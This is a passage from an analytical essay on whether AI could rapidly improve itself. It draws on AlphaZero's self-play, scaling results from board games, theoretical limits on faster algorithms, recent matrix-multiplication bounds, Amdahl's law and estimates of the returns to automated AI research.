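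Thorstad also uses the work of Thompson and colleagues to argue that if exponential growth in compute brings only linear growth in intelligence, then exponential growth in intelligence would require compute to grow faster than any exponential. He invites anyone who thinks Elo and the other measures are poor stand-ins for intelligence to name better ones that do grow exponentially, and says that nobody had done so when he wrote.

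Steady exponential improvement wouldn't show up as exponential growth in Elo ratings, because a player whose odds of winning multiply at a constant rate gains rating points in a straight line. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, though companies also multiplied their compute over the same period. Even if the time horizon is a flawed measure of research ability, the claim that performance rises at best linearly "across almost any metric" no longer holds. Thorstad also asks for evidence that high growth would last, which a few years of fast growth can't provide.

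### Programs that taught themselves

In October 2017, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went within days from playing random moves to playing far better than the best human players. It started with only the rules. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying thousands of human games, according to DeepMind (2017), the company that built them.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that learns Go by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network gives each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search then tries 1,600 continuations, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly, and usually picks a better move than the network's first guess. After the program plays a whole game this way, training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner.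 The improved network helps the next search find even better moves, which become the next training examples.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table shows the ratings from a tournament with five seconds per move.

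| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The last row is the most informative for the argument about exponential search. Without looking ahead, the network was only 89 points weaker than the program that had beaten a professional two years earlier with 176 graphics chips. Learned judgement had replaced a great deal of search, but search still helped, since looking ahead added another 2,130 points.

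The researchers also tested two changes to the network's design, and each added about 600 points. At the average rate for Go, gaining 600 points through hardware would take about 275 times the compute. People came up with both changes, and an AI doing research would have to find improvements like these itself.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, trained AlphaZero, a more general version, on all three games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) after two hours, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. Full training took nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), yet shogi took only a third longer to train. The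 size of a search space is evidently a poor guide to how long a program takes to learn good judgement in that space.

AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second in chess, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and still beat it with a tenth of the thinking time. Some readers of an earlier version of the paper called the match unfair because Stockfish had to move within a minute and couldn't use its library of openings. The match in the published version had normal time limits, and AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening library.

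Over 1,000 games of chess, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 57% is equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly what chess programs gained in an ordinary year on Felten's graph. Frequent draws compress the scale at this level, but AlphaZero's radically new method overtook decades of work in four hours and then stopped only slightly ahead of it.

The nine hours of training also understate the computation involved. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games of chess, or about 1,360 a second. Five thousand TPUs generated these games, which would have taken a single TPU more than five years.

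### Trading training for search

A developer can use compute to train a better model or to let an existing model think longer about each question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls these training-time and test-time scaling. AI companies now do both, and a simple board game provides a clean measurement of how much of one kind of compute can replace the other.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. On the largest, ten times as much training allowed a network to play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. Jones had expected training to need much more compute than search for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position,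 while training has to improve play in every position.

If the same rate held for AI research, a company could let its current model think 15 times as long and get the benefit of a training run ten times as large, without waiting for that run. Its chips would then support only a fifteenth as many AI researchers, which would reduce Chan and colleagues' estimate from 20 million to 1.3 million, still a very large workforce. The gain would also run out eventually, since Jones found that more search helped any one network a lot at first and then less and less.

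The experiments also show how the compute needed for learning grows with the difficulty of a problem. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so it grew exponentially with board size. But it grew far more slowly than the number of possible arrangements of the board. Going from a 9 × 9 board to a 10 × 10 one adds 19 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, and this multiplies the number of arrangements by more than a billion.

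Before reaching perfect play, a network gained about 500 Elo points from ten times the training compute, twice the rate for chess. That multiplies the odds of winning by 18, which makes strength proportional to compute raised to the power 1.25. Replacing the 0.6 from chess with 1.25 in Felten's argument gives a finite-time singularity. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar power for Jones's data, about 1.3, but finds that this power doesn't match the results for Connect Four and Pentago. The analogy with games can therefore support either fading or explosive self-improvement, depending on the game and the scale.

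Jones saw no sudden jumps in performance as compute increased, and had been unsure beforehand whether to expect any. A jump would have suggested that a network had found a key insight. He warned that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### Forty years, fourteen months or four hours

How long machines took to pass people depends heavily on what one counts.

| Task | From | To | Time |
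|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all programs | First full game, 1957 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 40 years |
| Go, all programs | First program, 1970 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 46 years |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Random play | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |
| Chess, AlphaZero | Random play | Stronger than Stockfish | 4 hours |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

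The first two rows include all the research that went into the programs. The next two cover single training runs, which used methods that people had already spent years developing. The time between successive versions is a better guide to whether AI could become superhuman within weeks. AlphaGo took 15 months to go from beating the European champion to winning 60 games in a row against top professionals, a gain of about 1,700 points. Each training run was short, but people needed months to work out what to train next.

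The period in the last row is similar in length. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level, and the best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5% of 50 problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish the best models.

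Between the two scores, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 that fixed errors affecting 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, the early score would have been about 9% on the sound problems.

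Converted to odds, the rise from 5% to 97.6% is worth about 1,150 Elo points, a gain that took chess programs about 30 years at their average pace. The comparison is loose, since a list of problems isn't an opponent, but it does show that progress in a hard intellectual field can be faster than it was in chess. The rise still took 14 months rather than weeks, and it wasn't a case of AI improving itself on fixed hardware. Several generations of models contributed, while companies bought more chips and people directed the research.

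### Does AI research have what made self-play fast?

People wrote AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and it stayed the same throughout training, so self-play made AlphaZero a better player without improving the algorithm. Self-play is a useful example for recursive self-improvement only if AI research shares the conditions that made self-play fast.

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of chess because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move. It could therefore try out a line of play with very little computation. A commenter on Felten's post noted that board games are also convenient because both players see everything, nothing is left to chance, and the possible moves are clearly defined.

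AI researchers have no such simulator for a large model, so they have to train it to find out how well it works. They can first run small experiments and use scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of large training runs from those of small ones. Jones found that results on small Hex boards accurately predicted results on larger ones, and that each additional board size improved the predictions. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that scaling laws are regularities within the range of experiments that produced them, and they may fail for a new kind of design, which would be the most likely source of a large gain.

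A company could at least run a great many small experiments. Jones trained a near-perfect player for the 9 × 9 board in under three hours on one consumer graphics card. With 100,000 of those cards, a company could run 44 million such experiments in 55 days, which is as many as the games of chess AlphaZero played in training. In the same time, it could run at most a few full-scale experiments.

AlphaZero also had a clear score. Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and its only task was to get the best result. Mathematics comes close to having such a score, because a program can check a final answer or a fully formal proof, and this probably helps explain the rise in FrontierMath results. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, also have a clear score, but others, such as choosing a research direction, don't.

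AlphaZero also relied on learned judgement, which spared it from searching most of the game tree. EURISKO lacked this judgement and depended on Lenat to discard its bad ideas. A model could in principle learn to predict which experiments will succeed, as AlphaZero's network learned to predict which moves would win. To learn this as AlphaZero did, it would need the results of a great many experiments. Experiments on small models could supply these within weeks, but the judgement learned from them might not carry over to large models.

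## Is there always another speedup to find?

Self-improvement on fixed hardware depends on finding better algorithms, so it ends when there are none left to find. For some tasks, a proof shows that this point is close. One example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. A program that always sorts correctly therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, and no method of this kind can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than 2.5%.

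The limit applies only to sorting by comparison, though, and a proof that one approach has no speedups left doesn't rule out faster approaches. Gwern points out that programs mostly sort numbers or text, which counting sort and radix sort can do in time proportional to n. For example, a program can sort a million people by age by going through the list once and putting each person in one of about 120 boxes, without comparing any two people.

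### No fastest program

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. He showed that for any size of speedup, such as from 2ᵗ steps to t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs. The same is true of each faster program, so the speedups never end.

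Blum's speedup theorem does not imply endless self-improvement, because it gives no method for finding the faster programs. The speedup can also fail on a finite number of inputs, which could include every input that anyone will ever use. Blum constructed his problems so that every program for them could be sped up, and nobody has shown that training a neural network is such a problem.

Leonid Levin described a nearly opposite result in 1973. For any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, his universal search is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each one a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. The search stops when a program produces a correct answer. If the best program is L bits long and takes t steps, the search takes roughly 2ᴸ × t steps.

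The factor 2ᴸ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so complexity theory ignores it, but it makes the method useless in practice. For a program of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a version for self-improvement that would search all possible source code up to some length and pick whatever provably works better. Yampolskiy calls it optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

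The practical gains therefore come from reducing the constant, and they can be enormous. Levin's factor is so large because the search spends such a tiny share of its time on the right program. A language model that has learned from a great deal of code tries sensible programs far more often than random ones. If it proposed the right program once in a million attempts, the factor would fall from 10³⁰¹ to a million. Learning to judge moves helped Go programs in a similar way.

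### A machine that needs proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal. Another part searches systematically for a proof that switching to some new code now will achieve more than keeping the old code and searching for longer. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch, which can replace any of its code, including the proof search. Schmidhuber argued that every change would be the best one available, given the axioms, because each proof also takes into account the option of waiting for something better.

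Requiring a proof rules out nearly all the improvements that have advanced AI. DeepMind's researchers, for example, had to run tests to learn that their two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network helped. To prove it, they would have needed a mathematical account of how training turns millions of games into good judgement, which nobody has. For a system that learns from human language, a proof would also require axioms about what people write.

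Even if a proof exists, a systematic search for it faces the same combinatorial explosion as Levin's method. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for this purpose leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine might have to pass up some real improvements that it can't prove. Yampolskiy cites researchers who concluded that a program can realistically reprogram itself only by experiment. Experiments are less reliable than proofs, as Lenat found when EURISKO damaged itself, and they take time and compute.

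A self-improving program can also run out of improvements quickly. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. To use illustrative figures, applying it to its own code might make it 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and no faster after a few more rounds. The gains stop because the faster version applies the same optimizations as the original, just in less time. For self-improvement to continue, the program has to get better at finding new optimizations.

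### A survey of 113 problems

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting by comparison or finding the shortest path through a network. The paper counts a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

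Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone had replaced an exponential method with a much slower-growing one. The results for the rest depend heavily on the size of the problem, n:

| Size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
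| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved as fast as hardware only on problems with about a trillion items. Size matters because when a new algorithm's running time grows more slowly with the number of items, its advantage over the old one increases as items are added. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, better algorithms bring a 15-fold gain with 100 items and about a four-million-fold gain with 100 million. Sherry and Thompson infer that better algorithms have been especially important in machine learning, which uses very large datasets.

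Improvements were rare but large. On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 of them after its first algorithm. The best algorithm for constructing optimal search trees went from exponential time to n³ and then to n log n, all in 1971, and has not improved since. Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and slowed in later decades.

The slowdown might mean that the remaining ideas are harder to find, or that researchers have turned to approximate methods. A simpler explanation is that many problems have no room left for this kind of improvement. According to *Algorithm Improvement*, the abstract of a keynote talk on the survey, nearly two-thirds of the algorithms already have the best possible growth rate.

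### Progress that the survey misses

An algorithm can become much faster in practice without any change in its worst-case growth. Integer programming, for example, is the NP-hard problem of finding the best plan in whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send to each depot. Thorsten Koch and colleagues reported in 2022 that better software alone had still made integer-programming solvers about 50 times as fast between 2001 and 2020. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half years. Hardware became about 20 times as fast over the same period. For linear programming, an easier problem that allows fractions, the gain from software was only about ninefold.

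The average speedup of 50 leaves out some of the largest gains. Modern solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and the speedup on those problems can't be calculated without a finishing time for the old solver.

SAT solvers, which look for a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions, have a similar history. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The algorithmic gains came from exploiting patterns in the cases people actually need to solve.

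### Half a century of matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. The trick also works when each entry is itself a table, so a program can keep dividing large tables into quarters. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807. For n = 1,024, this reduces the multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

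The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω (omega). It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. The best proven upper bound fell quickly for two decades, and then hardly moved for 36 years:

| Year | ω is at most about | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven multiplications |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Improved laser method |
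| 2023 | 2.371866 | Further refinement |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Further refinement |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Refinement with help from AI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's new proof |

If running time followed the exponent exactly, all the refinements between 1990 and August 2026 would save about 4% on tables with 10,000 rows. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues made the last of them in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They used machine learning methods to adjust 7 million parameters, where earlier researchers had managed about 25,000. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve then improved the optimizing program, and that improvement produced about 40% of the total reduction of 0.00016 in the exponent. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the exponent by a further 0.00002.

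The jump to 2.25 came from a different idea. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains that the laser method starts with an efficient calculation in which many matrix products overlap, then discards part of the structure to separate them. OpenAI's proof keeps that structure and merges the products into one larger product. Li shows that this step alone, applied to Strassen's starting point from 1987, lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322. Researchers had spent more than thirty years refining the laser method without this idea, which would have lowered the bound more than their refinements did.

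The proof of the 2.25 bound starts with polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each normally means multiplying 100 pairs of coefficients. But a program can use only 19 multiplications if it evaluates both polynomials at 19 points, multiplies the values, and works out which polynomial fits the results. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) show how to combine such polynomial products to get large matrix products. They also prove that no combination of the same ingredients can give a bound below 2.25.

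In 2015, mathematicians proved that a broad version of the laser method could never get below 2.3078 from its usual starting point, but OpenAI's proof avoided that limit by using another method. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that no method at all can get below 2.25, and this limit may be more final. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, the argument is that faster matrix multiplication would make it impossibly easy to check a list for repeated entries.

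The upper bound is much better established than the lower one. Within weeks, several papers, including *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), had reproved the upper bound in different ways. The lower bound had not been independently reviewed when NDTV reported it in *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*. The computer-checked version of its proof covers only methods that never divide. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* also reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three other papers in October because of a sign error.

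None of this makes AI training faster. The constant factors of the 1990 algorithm and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. OpenAI's proof of the 2.25 bound doesn't contain an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't give a table size at which the result would save time. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm. OpenAI's proof is strong evidence that an AI can find an idea that experts missed for decades, but finding such an idea doesn't necessarily make the AI faster.

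### A trend for many, a guarantee for none

Progress on a single algorithm is hard to predict because it depends on a few rare ideas. If the matrix multiplication exponent had kept falling as it did from 1969 to 1990, it would have reached 2 by about 2008. At the much slower rate between 1990 and August 2026, it would have taken about a thousand more years to reach 2.25, but it got there in October 2026.

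Progress can look much steadier across many algorithms than in a single one. Sherry and Thompson counted 163 improvements to the 113 algorithm families they studied over about eighty years, or roughly two a year. That average is little help in predicting when a particular family will improve next, or whether it ever will. People who argue for an intelligence explosion by assuming that algorithmic efficiency will keep doubling are relying on an average of this kind. An AI company can work on its chip code, network design, training data and many other parts at once, so it doesn't need a breakthrough in any one of them. The average rate of improvement can still fall if many of these parts approach their limits at the same time.

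The rate of algorithmic progress can also fall if the conditions that produced it change. A post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias suggests that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. The refinement of August 2026, for example, required a calculation with 280 times as many parameters. Hardware would barely change during a leap lasting weeks, so progress might be slower than the historical average.

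### AlphaEvolve and Amdahl's law

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and error. A person supplies a task, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. A language model proposes changes to the code, the evaluator tests the results, and the best programs become the starting points for the next round.

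*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14. For example, it multiplied two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. As with human efforts, most of the problems yielded nothing new, and many of the gains were small.

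DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve the code that trains its Gemini models, a direct but modest case of AI speeding up AI development. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel (a small program that does arithmetic on the chip) 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The difference between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part that takes up a share p of the total time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

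1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. A company could still double its training speed through 1% cuts in training time, but it would need 69 of them.

The law applies to organizations too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of the code then became a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

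### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic gives each new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

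On this task, AI went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it in 11 months. The comparison with a person somewhat favors the AI, because a person with weeks instead of hours would presumably find more speedups. But the comparison between models is like-for-like, and it suggests they had become much better at finding speedups in existing code.

The figure of 52 itself means less. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. A company's main training code probably contains far less waste, because expert engineers have already worked on it for years. The trend also can't continue for long, since another 11 months at the same pace would bring the speedup to about 900, which is possible only if the original code wastes 99.9% of its running time.

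The gains don't compound, because every model starts from the same code. Claude Mythos Preview worked from the original program, not the version Claude Opus 4 had made 3 times as fast. The task also fixes the goal, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide what to train or invent a method that makes the trained AI more capable.

Amdahl's law gives an idea of how much such a skill could speed up a whole research programme, depending on how much of the total time it affects:

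| Share of the total time affected | Overall gain if that share becomes 3 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.9 times | 34 times | 100 times |

If the skill affects half of the time or less, the rise from 3 to 52 hardly matters. If it affects 99%, the rise makes the whole programme more than ten times as fast as before. To speed up the whole programme a hundredfold, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work almost instantly, including the parts that have no automatic score.

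## What do measurements of AI research say about its returns?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. In the standard equation, progress stays steady only while extra effort exactly makes up for extra difficulty. Over a period of steady progress, therefore,

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

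If efficiency doubles twice a year while research effort doubles once, r is 2. If both triple every year, r is 1. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind outside AI in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that steady progress took more and more research in fields as different as computer chips, farming and drug development. By the time of the paper, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

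That implies a high r for chips, even though it looks like bad news for an intelligence explosion. Over some forty years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors about twenty times, so r was roughly 5. Chip progress didn't become explosive because people still did most of the research, and better chips didn't increase the number of researchers. The figure also doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which buys equipment as well as labour. In a rapid takeoff on existing machines, only the labour would grow, so r would be lower.

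### Counting papers and salaries

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for the AI subfields of computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards). It used the number of papers published each year as a proxy for research effort, and existing estimates of how fast each subfield's software had improved as the measure of output.

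The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so their data are compatible with either fading or acceleration.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Counting every vision paper as well would include much irrelevant research. The output data are also poor, because they give only an average rate of improvement for each subfield over the whole period.

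Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. About two thirds of research spending went on compute and one third on staff. Weighted by those shares, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r at 0.96, just below 1. This method leaves out academic research, which companies also draw on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

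The estimates fall much further if AI can multiply only the labour. When compute makes up two thirds of the effort and stays fixed, doubling labour alone adds only a third as many doublings of effort as doubling both. Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three to allow for this, which brings every central estimate below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

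Whether to divide by three depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using 27 yearly observations from four AI companies, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. Using total research compute, they found that labour and compute replaced each other easily, in which case no division would be needed. They found almost no substitution when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and in that case extra labour alone could not sustain an explosion at any plausible r.

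### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

The numerator of the fraction is almost as uncertain as the denominator. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Two papers Ho co-wrote put the gain at threefold a year (2024) and sixfold a year (2025). Aaron Scher's median estimate was sixteenfold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

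These differences greatly affect r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at the leading companies has tripled every year, based on estimates of their staff and chips. The table combines that assumption with different rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1 |
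| 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 3.6 |

One way to measure gains in efficiency is to compare the training compute of similarly capable models released at different dates. But companies rarely publish those figures, and a few unusual models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

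Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho's 2024 paper did this, assuming that all companies had equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill later argued that this assumption was false and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

Some of the measured gains would also be of little use to a self-improving AI. In distillation, developers train a small model to copy a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The measured efficiency gain is more than thirtyfold, but it depends on someone having trained the larger model first. Distillation can allow more AI researchers to run on the same compute without helping the best model become more capable.

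Better training data probably explains another large share of the progress. An AI could help by filtering text, writing new exercises and building environments where models can practise. But for tasks without an automatic check, someone still has to find out whether models learn the right things from the new data.

### From 4.5 months to one week

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up once AI does all the research. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent software progress. The pace becomes ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take

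4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The next table extends the same series. Only the first doubling and the 17 months come from the paper; the other figures are simple arithmetic.

| Doublings completed | Efficiency compared with the start | Months since full automation | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 0 | 4.5 months |
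| 3 | 8 times | 10.5 | 2 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 15.1 | 26 days |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.2 | 12 days |
| 11 | 2,048 times | 17.8 | 1 week |

After eleven doublings, near month 18, the next doubling would take about a week, and the series would reach infinity less than a month later. As in the case where the first doubling takes six months, a hundredfold gain in four weeks becomes possible only after more than a year of fast progress, when efficiency is already more than a thousand times its starting level.

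The 17-month figure depends on the individual values of λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain to twofold at most. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data can't determine the two exponents well, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. With the same ratio, progress would reach the tenfold pace after 23 months if λ were 1, and after about 44 months if it were 0.5.

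The uncertainty in r matters even more. With λ = 1 and the same first doubling, the pace increases tenfold after about 11 months at the upper end of the interval for language models, and after nearly eight years at the lower end, 1.07. In the slower case, efficiency would first have to double about 51 times, a more than quadrillionfold increase, and it would very probably reach a limit before then. An r slightly above 1 therefore makes progress accelerate in the equation but may never produce a noticeable explosion.

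The calculation's starting speed also doesn't match the data used to estimate r for language models. In that data, efficiency triples every year, so the first doubling would take 7.6 months. If the calculation started there, with everything else unchanged, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 29 months. But if the faster doubling time of 4.5 months is right, r for language models should also be higher, and progress would speed up sooner.

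The calculation may underestimate progress in the first months, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers. Phil Trammell doubts that so many could do useful work at once. According to the summary of his July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people's ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results may limit what millions of virtual researchers can achieve.

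### Did research or compute bring the gains?

Estimates of r usually count all the growth in efficiency as the result of research, but some of it may have come from using more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Ho describes in detail for Epoch AI. They compared a modern transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with an older type called an LSTM.

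In training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. In runs 30 times as large, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. Researchers made each discovery once, and the benefit kept growing because companies kept training with more compute.

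If compute had stayed fixed, the same discoveries would have brought a much smaller gain. An r estimated from this history would therefore be too high for an AI that has to improve itself on existing machines.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose an AI's capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of its algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing unless T also rises. Past data could therefore show rapid gains from algorithms even though a burst of automated research would stall at once.

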